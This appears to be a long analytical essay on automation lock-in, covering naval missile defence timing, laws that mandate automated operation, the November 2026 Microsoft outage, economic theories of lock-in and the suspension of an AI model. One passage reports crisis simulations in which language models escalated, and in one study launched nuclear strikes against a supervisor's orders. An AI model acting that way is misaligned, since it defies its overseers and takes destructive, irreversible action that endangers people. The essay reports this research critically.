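For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 28 kilometres. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that flies at 900 metres a second.

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time left to identify it and fire |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 93 seconds | 71 seconds |
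| 900 metres a second | 31 seconds | 20 seconds |

An officer could make one decision in 20 seconds, though not a careful one. If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has two seconds for each and has no time for a second shot if an interceptor misses. A ship's last defence is usually a gun with a range of a kilometre or two, and the faster missile crosses two kilometres in 2.2 seconds.

Navies have therefore used automatic modes for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can search for a target, track it and fire without a further command. Aegis, the American system that guides longer-range interceptors, has a mode that fires on anything that meets criteria the crew set in advance. People choose when to switch these modes on and can stop them. The systems rely on conventional software and predate modern AI.

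An opponent sets the limit on a defender's delay, whereas an unstable aircraft's limit comes from its shape. A rival that buys the faster missile cuts the defender's time to respond from 71 seconds to 20, and the defender can't recover that time by hiring better officers.

Keeping a person involved in the decision doesn't always prevent mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers fired because they believed they were under attack. People who have only seconds to act and no information beyond the machine's classification will usually agree with it.

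### Escalation before anyone can intervene

Many strategists worry that two opposing automatic systems could turn one mistake into a battle. Suppose each shot provokes r further shots on average. If r is below 1, the exchange dies out after a total of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

shots, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, it can keep growing until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out. With r at 2 and ten seconds between rounds, the sixth round of replies, one minute after the first shot, has 64 shots. People who pause to ask whether the first shot was an accident lower r, and automatic retaliation takes away the pause. In the flash crash of 2010, programs also reacted to each other faster than anyone could understand, but an exchange was there to halt them. Two hostile navies have no exchange between them.

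Purely defensive systems probably keep r low, because an attacker whose missile is shot down loses only the missile and has little new reason to fire. The danger is greater when a system can attack aircraft and ships with people on board, as in the Tornado's case, and greatest when it can strike back at the enemy's territory by itself.

Armed forces are considering language models for advice and planning as well as for aiming weapons, which raises a related concern. The Pentagon's command strategy already aims to use AI to organise incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated at the start, some suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options,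 although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

These were role-playing exercises with no real consequences, and the models may have drawn on fiction in which such crises tend to go badly, so the results don't show what a model would do inside a real command system. They are still a good reason not to let a model act before human commanders have read its advice, but in a fast enough crisis the commanders may not have time to read it.

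Some strategists think states have little choice but to adopt military AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command increasingly essential to military strength, and believe that voluntary pauses by industry can't end the rivalry. They also say that technical work alone won't secure meaningful human control over such command systems. They propose deterrence as a safeguard, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. That might discourage a rival from racing ahead, but it wouldn't slow the weapons that states already have.

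### What an agreement to slow down needs

Rivals can agree on limits if each side can catch the other cheating in time. In the payoff table, two firms that agree to stay slow make 5 a year each. A firm that secretly buys speed makes 7 a year until the other finds out, and then both race and make 2 a year. Over ten years, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than six years. If the other firm finds out after one year, the cheater makes 25 in total instead of 50.

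The same reasoning is much less reassuring in a war, where a hidden advantage might decide the outcome in a day and leave no time to punish the cheat. Verification therefore has to detect cheating before the advantage can decide the war.

The United States and the Soviet Union managed this for some nuclear weapons because inspectors could measure them. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet examine a neural network and prove to other experts what it will do.

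Even a perfect inspection of software would soon be out of date, because a destroyer's automatic mode could be off when an inspector boards on Monday and on again by Tuesday. Limits on things that are visible and slow to change, such as how many launchers a country has and where it puts them, are easier to check. Keeping launchers far away is especially useful because it gives people time. A missile flying at 900 metres a second needs 3.7 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, and one flying at 300 metres a second needs 11 minutes. If aircraft or satellites can see the launch, a captain could spend most of that time finding out what is happening.

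In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain could see for himself when another ship violated it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with similar measures for military AI, ones that build confidence through openness instead of setting limits. They doubt that it is time for binding limits, because companies, not governments, lead AI development and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

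Good verification isn't enough to keep an agreement in force. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had well-tested inspection methods but still expired in February 2026. No treaty would bind the people who use ARTEX. Its developer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation.

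## Laws written for automated operation

A treaty can require rivals to slow down, but many laws push operators to automate. Some require machines, some set deadlines that people cannot meet, and others allow manual work but favour automated firms. An operator with enough staff, premises and willing customers could still find manual work illegal or unprofitable.

### Laws that require a machine

Airliners usually cruise between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where thin air makes pressure-based altimeters less precise. Controllers used to keep aircraft at these altitudes 2,000 feet apart vertically. Europe cut the distance to 1,000 feet in 2002 and the United States did the same in 2005, which raised the number of cruising levels in that band from 7 to 13.

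In return, every aircraft has to hold its height accurately. American rules require "at least one automatic altitude control system", which on most types must keep the aircraft within 65 feet of the chosen altitude in calm air. This is an ordinary autopilot function, not AI in the modern sense. A pilot can do the same by hand for a while, but few crews could keep it up for a whole Atlantic crossing. An airliner covers about 240 metres a second, so if its path tilts by a tenth of a degree, it leaves the 65-foot band in 47 seconds.

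An airline that wanted its pilots to fly by hand would normally have to stay below 29,000 feet, where jets burn more fuel. Controllers can make exceptions, and if an autopilot fails in cruise, they keep other traffic at least 2,000 feet above or below that aircraft or move it out of the band. They can easily do this for one aircraft, but if every aircraft went back to manual flying at once, the band would have only seven levels again, and controllers would have to delay flights or send them lower.

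The second American example is the market access rule for share trading, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must prevent mistakes "by rejecting orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters", and the SEC explained that firms have to apply them automatically. People can still decide what to buy and type in the order, but a broker would struggle to satisfy the rule by having a clerk read and approve each one.

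In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while staff tried to find the cause. The firm lost over $460 million. The following year the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires automated checks on orders before they reach the market. The rule requires automated checks because automated trading creates the danger, and a firm whose traders sent ten orders a day would need them much less.

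### Ten seconds for a payment, one hour for a video

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant euro transfers to reach the recipient's account "within 10 seconds", at any hour on any day of the year, though it doesn't explicitly require banks to use software. Banks in the euro area have had to receive these transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. A bank that offers ordinary euro transfers must also offer instant ones.

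If the sender's bank has no confirmation of a payment after ten seconds, it must return the money to the sender's account. A bank that handled these payments by hand would therefore see nearly all of them reversed. Customers can still hand in a paper form, and staff can process it at their own pace, because the ten seconds start only when the bank has entered the details into its system.

The regulation also removed a task that people used to do. Banks had often compared each payment with lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen, and staff had to review any payment with a similar name. Ten seconds is too short for that review, so banks must now check their own customers against the EU's lists "at least once every calendar day", which gives staff time to investigate a match before the customer next tries to pay.

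Before the regulation, banks could already send instant transfers through a voluntary scheme, but only about 11% of euro transfers were instant at the start of 2022. The law therefore went beyond existing industry practice. Slower transfers, which can take until the end of the next working day, remain legal, and a bank in trouble could ask customers to use them.

People can still meet another short EU deadline. Since June 2022, companies that host material from the public have had to remove terrorist content "within one hour of receipt of the removal order". A national authority issues the order and gives the exact web address, so nobody has to search for the content. An authority that has never sent a company an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending the first one. If a company cannot comply for technical reasons that are not its fault, the hour starts once the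 problem is over.

The European Commission counted 349 orders by the end of 2023, which is fewer than one a day for the whole EU. At that rate a company doesn't need a machine to handle them, but it does need somebody who will answer at any hour, which is a burden for a small company. If one person runs a forum, sleeps eight hours a night and has no alarm, an order arriving at a random time has a 29% chance of expiring before they wake up. A rota of three or four people with phones loud enough to wake them would fix this. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, but only for systematic or persistent failure.

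Finding every copy of a video is a different task. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours. Software blocked 1.2 million of them as people tried to upload them. Removing the other 300,000 by hand at one minute each would have taken 625 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting the time needed to find them. The EU regulation lets authorities demand extra measures from companies that terrorists use heavily, but doesn't let them require automated tools. In practice, a platform of Facebook's size has little choice but to use them. Large platforms now use machine learning for much of this work, so modern AI matters more here than in altitude control or payments.

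### A rule that ignores slow prices

In US share trading, Rule 611, also called the order protection rule or trade-through rule, stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. In an example from WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), one exchange offers shares at $29.99, and a rival cannot sell them at $30.00 until somebody has taken the cheaper offer. The rule neither bans manual prices nor sets a deadline for them.

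The rule protects only an "automated quotation", meaning a price at which a computer will "immediately and automatically" trade when an order arrives. If a dealer on a floor displayed the $29.99 offer and had to accept each order personally, everyone else could ignore it. The SEC's reason, given in its 2004 proposal, was that prices on manual markets, unlike those on automated markets, are not available immediately. This is fair to buyers, who might otherwise wait several seconds for a dealer and then learn that the shares had gone. But customers have little reason to leave orders with a dealer whose prices the rest of the market can ignore.

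In 2016 the SEC had to decide what "immediately" meant in its trading rules because a new exchange wanted to slow every order slightly. Its staff concluded that a deliberate delay was acceptable if it lasted less than a thousandth of a second, far less time than a person needs to respond.

Protection also brings an exchange customers it might not otherwise win. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains that once a new exchange displays a protected price, other firms must connect to it and pay for the connection and the data, even if it has hardly any trading. A new exchange run by people would not get this income.

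Floor dealers still handled most trading on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005, but the exchange automated much of it over the next two years. According to SEC figures, its share of trading in the companies listed on it fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, while its average time to fill a small order fell from 10 seconds to 0.7. The rule was not the only cause, since electronic rivals were already gaining customers, but it removed the protection that an older rule had given the exchange's slow prices.

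On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, with public comments open until 17 August (SEC, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that the rule was still in force in late October and that a senior official expected it to end in the first quarter of 2027. The SEC could still change its mind.

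Morrison Foerster (2026) point out that repeal would delete the terms "automated quotation" and "manual quotation" from the regulation, so the law would no longer rank one above the other. The SEC argues that markets have become so fast and well connected that they no longer need the rule, so repeal would not be a concession to people. Brokers would still owe their customers the best deal reasonably available, and the programs that look for it would have no new reason to wait for a dealer. The market access rule would stay, with only small changes to fit the repeal.

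### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The rules described so far bind companies that chose to automate. Procedural rules can also bind outsiders, such as a lawyer who must file a court document by a deadline and can do so only through the court's computer system.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, began to fail at 16:17 UTC on 12 November 2026, according to Outlook India's *The Microsoft Outage Exposed How Fragile The Connected Workplace Can Be*. Other Microsoft 365 services that depend on it, such as the calendar in Teams, also failed, and the disruption lasted about 24 hours. Microsoft said the fault came from an earlier network upgrade and surfaced after a more recent change, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook, Teams*. The company ruled out a cyberattack, and AI agents did not cause the failure.

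Brazil's courts kept their filing systems running, but many of the emailed codes that lawyers use to log in did not arrive. The Supreme Court acknowledged this in a statement reported by Correio Braziliense's *STF suspende prazos processuais após pane em serviços da Microsoft* (2026), adding that its other systems were working and its judges were still deciding cases online.

The bar association asked for relief. Último Segundo's *Fachin suspende prazos processuais por falhas na Microsoft* (2026) quotes its argument that letting deadlines run as if nothing had happened could compromise the right to a full defence. On Friday 13 November, Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, suspended court deadlines nationwide for Thursday and Friday, so a lawyer with 15 working days to appeal now had 17. He also told judges to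 consider other cases in which lawyers could prove that the outage had affected them, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Fachin suspende contagem de prazos processuais em todo País* (2026).

Brazilian law extends a deadline automatically when a court's system fails. Officials certify the failure afterwards, and lawyers can use the certificate as proof. CNJ's *Certidão* (2026), for example, confirms that a login fault blocked access to court notices on and off throughout 30 April. In November the filing systems were working, so the automatic extension did not clearly apply and somebody had to issue an order. The order came a day after the trouble started, too late to reassure anyone whose deadline expired on Thursday night.

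Outside services other than email can also lock lawyers out. Many courts check a lawyer's identity against the bar association's national register. When the association planned maintenance on its data centre in 2025, CNJ (2025) warned that thousands of lawyers could lose access to the filing systems.

A court that loses all its computer systems does the same thing on a larger scale. When this happened to Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) in November 2020, the court suspended every sitting and deadline until 9 November and stayed open on an emergency footing (STJ, 2020). Neither court told lawyers to file on paper. Brazil's courts receive more than 35 million new cases a year, nearly all of them electronic, or about 140,000 each working day. If lawyers had delivered two days' worth on paper, clerks would have had to scan it all before the judges could use it.

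Suspending the duty was probably the right choice, because filing deadlines are set only by law and moving one by two days harms few people. But filing still stopped for the lawyers who could not log in, since they did not file by other means. A cheaper and better fallback would be a second way to send the code, such as a text message. In *Questions for Public Administrations* (2026), The Document Foundation afterwards asked governments which court procedures have an independent fallback. The foundation has an interest in the answer because it produces LibreOffice, which competes with Microsoft's office software, but courts should still be able to answer the question.

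A regulator can't help hospitals by postponing a deadline when nobody can read email, because they still need bandages that day. NHS Supply Chain, which buys and delivers goods for England's health service, reported late orders and late referral forms for home deliveries. Its warehouses and lorries kept working, suppliers used a web portal, and staff telephoned customers, according to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the calls achieved. The organisation had prepared for such days at least on paper, with separate continuity plans for many different scenarios (NHS Supply Chain, 2024).

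Worcestershire County Council had the same problem as the Brazilian courts. People could not log in to its social care portals because the emails that confirm their identity did not arrive. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that the council gave out telephone numbers for urgent referrals. Referrals about children at risk can't wait until Monday, and the council still had people who could take the details by telephone. In Singapore, the Intellectual Property Office declared the Friday an excluded day for its registries, much as Brazil had done for its courts.

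### Laws that protect human operation

Several places have laws similar to Sweden's requirement that food shops and pharmacies take cash. Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash at staffed premises in October 2024, and New York City has banned most shops from refusing cash since November 2020.

New York's law lets a shop refuse cash if it has a machine that loads the customer's money onto a prepaid card without a fee. This still protects people who have no bank account, which was the law's purpose, but the shop can comply without a cash drawer or anyone who knows how to balance one. If its card terminals fail, the prepaid cards are useless too. Sweden's rule is a better fallback because it applies at staffed tills, where somebody has to handle the money.

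The EU's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. Article 14 says that people must be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems in use, such as those that score loan applicants, select job candidates or help to run electricity supplies. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

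None of this requires an organisation to keep a manual process. A bank could meet the oversight duty by training two people to monitor its credit model and switch it off when necessary, even if nobody at the bank could still assess a loan. Switching off the model would be lawful, but it would stop all lending.

One paragraph of the article does preserve human work. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance from a camera image, the organisation may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the system produced 1,000 matches a day and each check took five minutes, the organisation would need 21 people working full time. With fewer staff, it could act on fewer matches. The Act permits exceptions for police, border and asylum work where the two checks are disproportionate under national or EU law, and the authorities that do this work are some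 of the most likely users.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### How hard the legal obstacles are

Law is the easiest of the eight conditions to change, and changing it can take less time than training a generation of floor dealers. Fachin suspended every court deadline in Brazil in a day. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the postponement became law eight months later. If the SEC keeps to its official's forecast, Rule 611 will end within ten months of the proposal.

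Some rules are hard to repeal. A country could restore 2,000-foot separation in its own airspace, but flights would have to change altitude at the border, so neighbours would need to agree. The SEC adopted Rule 611 by only three votes to two, yet the rule lasted more than twenty years, and small exchanges that earn fees because of it have good reason to defend it.

Even a quick repeal would often achieve little, because other obstacles would remain.

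| Rule | Who could change it | What would remain after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic altitude control | Aviation regulators, with their neighbours | Less room in the sky, since aircraft flown by hand need more space |
| Automatic checks on orders | SEC | Orders that arrive faster than staff can read them |
| Ten-second transfers | EU lawmakers | Shops and customers who expect the money at once |
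| One-hour removal | EU lawmakers | Very little for small sites, but millions of copies for large ones |
| Protection for automated prices | SEC | Trading programs that prefer prices they can reach instantly |

In most of these rows the law is not the main obstacle. Europe's payments come closest to an exception. A small bank that found the ten-second service too expensive could drop it the day after repeal, and its customers could go back to transfers that arrive the next day, as nearly nine in ten euro transfers did in early 2022. Going back would be harder after a decade in which landlords, shops and suppliers had become used to receiving the money before handing over keys or goods.

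Laws that protect human operation are just as easy to repeal, and repeal would take effect much faster. If a government abolished the two-person check on camera matches, an organisation could move all 21 checkers to other work within a week. If the government restored the check a few years later, the organisation would have to find and train 21 people before it could lawfully act on as many matches as before. Such laws are therefore more useful while the people they protect are still in their jobs.

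## How lock-in builds up over time

The cost of taking a task back from machines tends to rise for years after the handover. Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Lock-in occurs when switching to an alternative costs more than staying, even if the alternative would have been the better choice at the start. Economists developed the theory around typewriters, factories and power stations, so none of its standard cases involves modern AI.

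### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how lock-in begins. Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. It then appeared in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. People adopt one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep their choice permanently. Half of them, type R, prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people use it, for instance because engineers learn from its faults. The two types arrive in random order, and each person chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at the time.

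Suppose R gets 10 from A and 5 from B, S gets the reverse, and every earlier user of a technology adds 2 to its value for everybody. With n users of each technology, R chooses B only if

$$5 + 2n_B > 10 + 2n_A$$

which means that B has to be at least three users ahead. The same lead for A wins over S. A short run of arrivals might go like this.

| Arrival | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
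|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |
| 9 | S | 17 | 14 | A | 5 |

The eighth person would have preferred B but takes A, because A is three users ahead. Everyone after that also chooses A, so the lead keeps growing. If the same nine people had arrived with three of the S types first, all nine would have chosen B. With these numbers, one side reaches the boundary after nine arrivals on average. A technology that is one user ahead wins two times in three, and one that is two ahead wins five times in six.

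The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each existing user, and B is worth 5 plus 2 for each existing user. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 20 people have chosen A, it is worth 30, but B would have been worth 45 if they had all chosen it instead. At the start, subsidies totaling just over 9, spread over the first three people, would have been enough to make B win. After 20 people have chosen A, it would take about 169, spread over the next 13 people, and if the government stopped halfway, people would go back to choosing A. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, makes this point about road and rail: small subsidies don't revive the mode that has fallen behind, and large ones drive out the other.

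The result holds only if returns keep rising. Arthur notes that if the gains from use run out, both technologies can share the market. The model also suits a choice between two machines better than a choice between a machine and a person, because the machine usually wins on cost, not by luck. The 1983 paper describes another route to lock-in, which Arthur considers the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, the conditions change, and by then users and other equipment have adjusted to it. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN. If the automation in the earlier sections has led to lock-in, most of it followed this route.

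### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard example of lock-in. Early typewriters jammed when typists struck keys in quick succession, and the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jamming. Remington began making his machine in 1873. In 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and engineers were already designing machines that did not need the layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY too.

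David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers had adapted to the Remington keyboard and which spread from the late 1880s. A typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire people who knew its layout, and as more typists learned QWERTY, offices that used it became cheaper to run. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a skill, so the machines were adapted to the people. In an automated warehouse, the people and the building are adapted to the machine, but in both cases whatever is easier to change is adapted to what is harder to change.

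David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a set of 1940s US Navy experiments with the rival Dvorak keyboard, in which faster typing seemed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior, and they retold their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They eventually tracked down a copy of the Navy report comparing typists trained on Dvorak and QWERTY. Fourteen typists trained on Dvorak for 83 hours and improved from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 others trained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests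 was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment.

In the 1950s a government agency commissioned Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, to run a more careful test. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

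The objection to the Navy study is convincing. Strong's test is weaker evidence that the market chose well, because it measured whether retraining is worthwhile for people who already know QWERTY. If it isn't, that is also what we would expect under lock-in. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite bear more directly on what beginners should have learned in 1890, and they found differences of a few percentage points at most. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for inferior products that stayed dominant in a laboratory market in 2009 and found none, though no laboratory can reproduce decades of habit.

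Both sides may be partly right, because an outcome can depend on accidents and still be a good one. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that historical accidents shaped QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that the layout and its foreign variants were highly efficient for the conditions they arose in.

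Whether QWERTY was an inferior keyboard layout matters more for government policy than for whether firms can go back to an older process. A bank can find it too expensive to leave a payment system even if that system was the best one available when it signed up. But if inferior technologies rarely win, a government has less reason to push firms back to what they did before.

### Arrangements that pay off together

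Arthur and David explain lock-in across a market. Lock-in can also build up inside a single firm, because the changes a firm makes around a machine often make each other more valuable. Economists call such changes complementary. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain why factories were adopting advanced equipment, quick response to customers and new forms of organisation at about the same time.

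Suppose a company with new warehouse software can make four changes: cut its stock, store goods at random, employ fewer people, and sign contracts promising next-day delivery. Each change earns $1 million a year by itself, plus $2 million for every other change already in place. Later, the software's fees rise and it makes more errors, so each change costs the company an extra $4.5 million a year.

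| Changes in place | Yearly gain at first ($ million) | Yearly gain after the software gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 |
| 3 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | −2 |

The company could make the changes one at a time and profit from each. Once all four were in place, undoing them all would gain it $2 million a year, but undoing only one would lose it another $2.5 million. For instance, if it rehired pickers but kept random storage, it would be paying them even though they couldn't find the goods.

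If a different manager controls each change, none has a reason to go first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change*, Milgrom and Roberts showed that interactions like these can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system through decentralised decisions. The same logic applies to dismantling one, so somebody with authority over all four managers has to order them to change back together.

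There is some evidence that firms benefit from making such changes together. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, based on a large survey of European firms in the 1990s, links the benefits of organisational changes to adopting them together. But successful firms may simply have had more money to change several things at once, so the survey doesn't prove that combining the changes caused the benefits.

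### Why the threshold for going back is higher

A firm that compares automation with manual work gets a different answer depending on which one it already has. Suppose software would save a firm S = $10 million a year, converting to it costs K = $20 million, and rebuilding the manual operation later would cost R = $100 million. The software also does harm of h a year through errors and outages. At a discount rate r of 10%, a steady yearly sum is worth ten times itself today. Automating pays if (S − h)/r is more than K, and going back pays if (h − S)/r is more than R. The two thresholds are therefore

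$$h < S - rK = 8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h > S + rR = 20$$

in millions of dollars a year. If the harm is $15 million, a firm that still works by hand won't automate. An identical firm that automated years ago will keep its software, although it would be $5 million a year better off if it had never bought it.

The upper threshold rises as the firm and its surroundings adjust. In the first year, while the clerks are still on the same floor, rebuilding might cost only $5 million, and the firm would go back once the harm passed $10.5 million. The threshold is also higher when the firm doesn't bear all the harm. If half of it falls on customers who have nowhere else to go, the total has to pass $40 million before going back pays.

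These figures assume that the firm knows the harm will stay the same. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit analysed how uncertainty affects decisions to enter and leave a market, and the same reasoning applies here. A firm that spent $100 million on going back when the harm was $21 million would regret it if the harm fell to $12 million a year later. So the firm does better to wait a little longer, in case the harm falls. The table gives the thresholds if the harm moves up and down at random, with no trend.

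| Typical change in harm over a year ($ million) | Automate if harm is below | Go back if harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 24.4 |

Uncertainty also makes a firm slower to automate, because it favours whatever the firm is already doing. Once the firm has automated, uncertainty makes it slower to return to manual work.

### Why firms cut their fallbacks one by one

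Much of the rebuilding cost arises because the firm cut its fallback to save money, which pays off only in the rare year when the machine fails. Suppose the fallback consists of clerks, a spare floor and a telephone line to the bank, each costing $1 million a year. Together they would prevent an $80 million loss in a failure with a 5% chance of happening each year. They are worth $4 million a year on average and cost $3 million, so the firm should keep them.

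A manager who cuts the spare floor saves $1 million a year but loses all the protection, because the clerks then have nowhere to work. The machine has an 81% chance of running for four years without failing, so the mistake will probably look like a success. After four years the manager may have moved on, having saved $4 million without a failure. The next manager finds clerks and a telephone line that cost $2 million a year and no longer protect against anything, and is right to cut both.

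Cuts by other firms add to lock-in, because a manual fallback is less useful when fewer counterparties accept manual dealings. Some operators weigh the costs openly, as NATS and its review panel did before rejecting the idea of typing in flight plans by hand on a large scale. The danger is greatest where nobody considers the parts of a process together.

Besides covering outages, a fallback keeps the cost of going back low, a benefit that even a careful calculation can leave out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the software's yearly harm will soon rise to $15 million and stay there. A firm that still has its clerks and floor could go back for $5 million. A firm without them would put up with a net loss of $5 million a year, equivalent to losing $50 million today. A 20% chance of saving the $45 million difference is worth $9 million, or about $0.9 million a year. In the example, this covers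 nearly a third of the fallback's cost, before counting outages.

### Carbon lock-in

The fullest account of how such forces combine across a whole society is about fossil fuels. Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in his 1999 doctoral thesis while trying to explain why low-carbon technologies that seemed worth adopting, even on cost, were spreading slowly although governments accepted that climate change was a threat.

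Unruh's explanation starts with individual machines, such as cars and power stations, and the companies that make them. These become parts of larger systems that include fuel pipelines, roads and grids, and each part makes the others more valuable. Governments step in to make the systems safe or available to everyone, and their rules then assume that the systems will continue. People also arrange their lives around the systems, for example by moving to suburbs they can reach only by car. Unruh called the combination of technology and institutions a "techno-institutional complex". Changing only the technology, the rules or people's habits achieves little while the others stay in place.

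Automation has been building up similar layers. Instant payments in Europe, for example, depend on banks' software and on a law, and shops and landlords may come to depend on these payments too. But a power station lasts for decades, while a firm may replace its software every few years. Software is therefore the easiest layer to change, and a firm can switch to newer software far more easily than to people.

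Unruh's account is difficult to test because almost any slow change could count as evidence of lock-in. Fossil fuels also persist partly for the simpler reason that, in most places, their users don't pay for the damage. The forces that cause lock-in can also help a rival technology. Solar panels, for example, have become much cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them, helped at first by large subsidies of the kind Arthur's model calls for.

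### The difference between costly and impossible

Lock-in can end without a government's help. Users of DOS, the operating system on most personal computers in the 1980s, moved to Windows within a few years, partly because they could keep their computers. Switching to Apple's Macintosh would have meant replacing them. But these users were moving to something new, which is easier than going back to a method whose practitioners have left.

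Lock-in is also a weaker condition than the physical and capacity limits in the earlier sections, because a firm can pay to escape it. The formula above assumes that $100 million always buys a manual operation, but in practice the firm must first hire and train people and find them somewhere to work. No amount of money could have put trained staff at 90 terminals by lunchtime on the day British flight-plan processing failed, or would ever let a pilot fly an X-29 without its computers.

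The theory also assumes that the old technology keeps working while its users decide whether to switch. An office could keep using QWERTY while it considered Dvorak, and a firm whose software has become too expensive can keep running it for the two or three years it takes to rebuild the manual operation. If the software fails, or a supplier or court suddenly cuts off access to it, the firm has neither the software nor a working manual operation during those years.

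## What happens when AI is withdrawn today

Customers have already lost access to an AI model at a few hours' notice, and they could get by because other models were still running. These episodes show how easily people can change models, but they provide little evidence of whether people could do the work by hand. Software development is the best place to look for such evidence, because AI now writes much of the new code and reviews a growing share of it.

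### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script to see when the model would stop answering and lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order.

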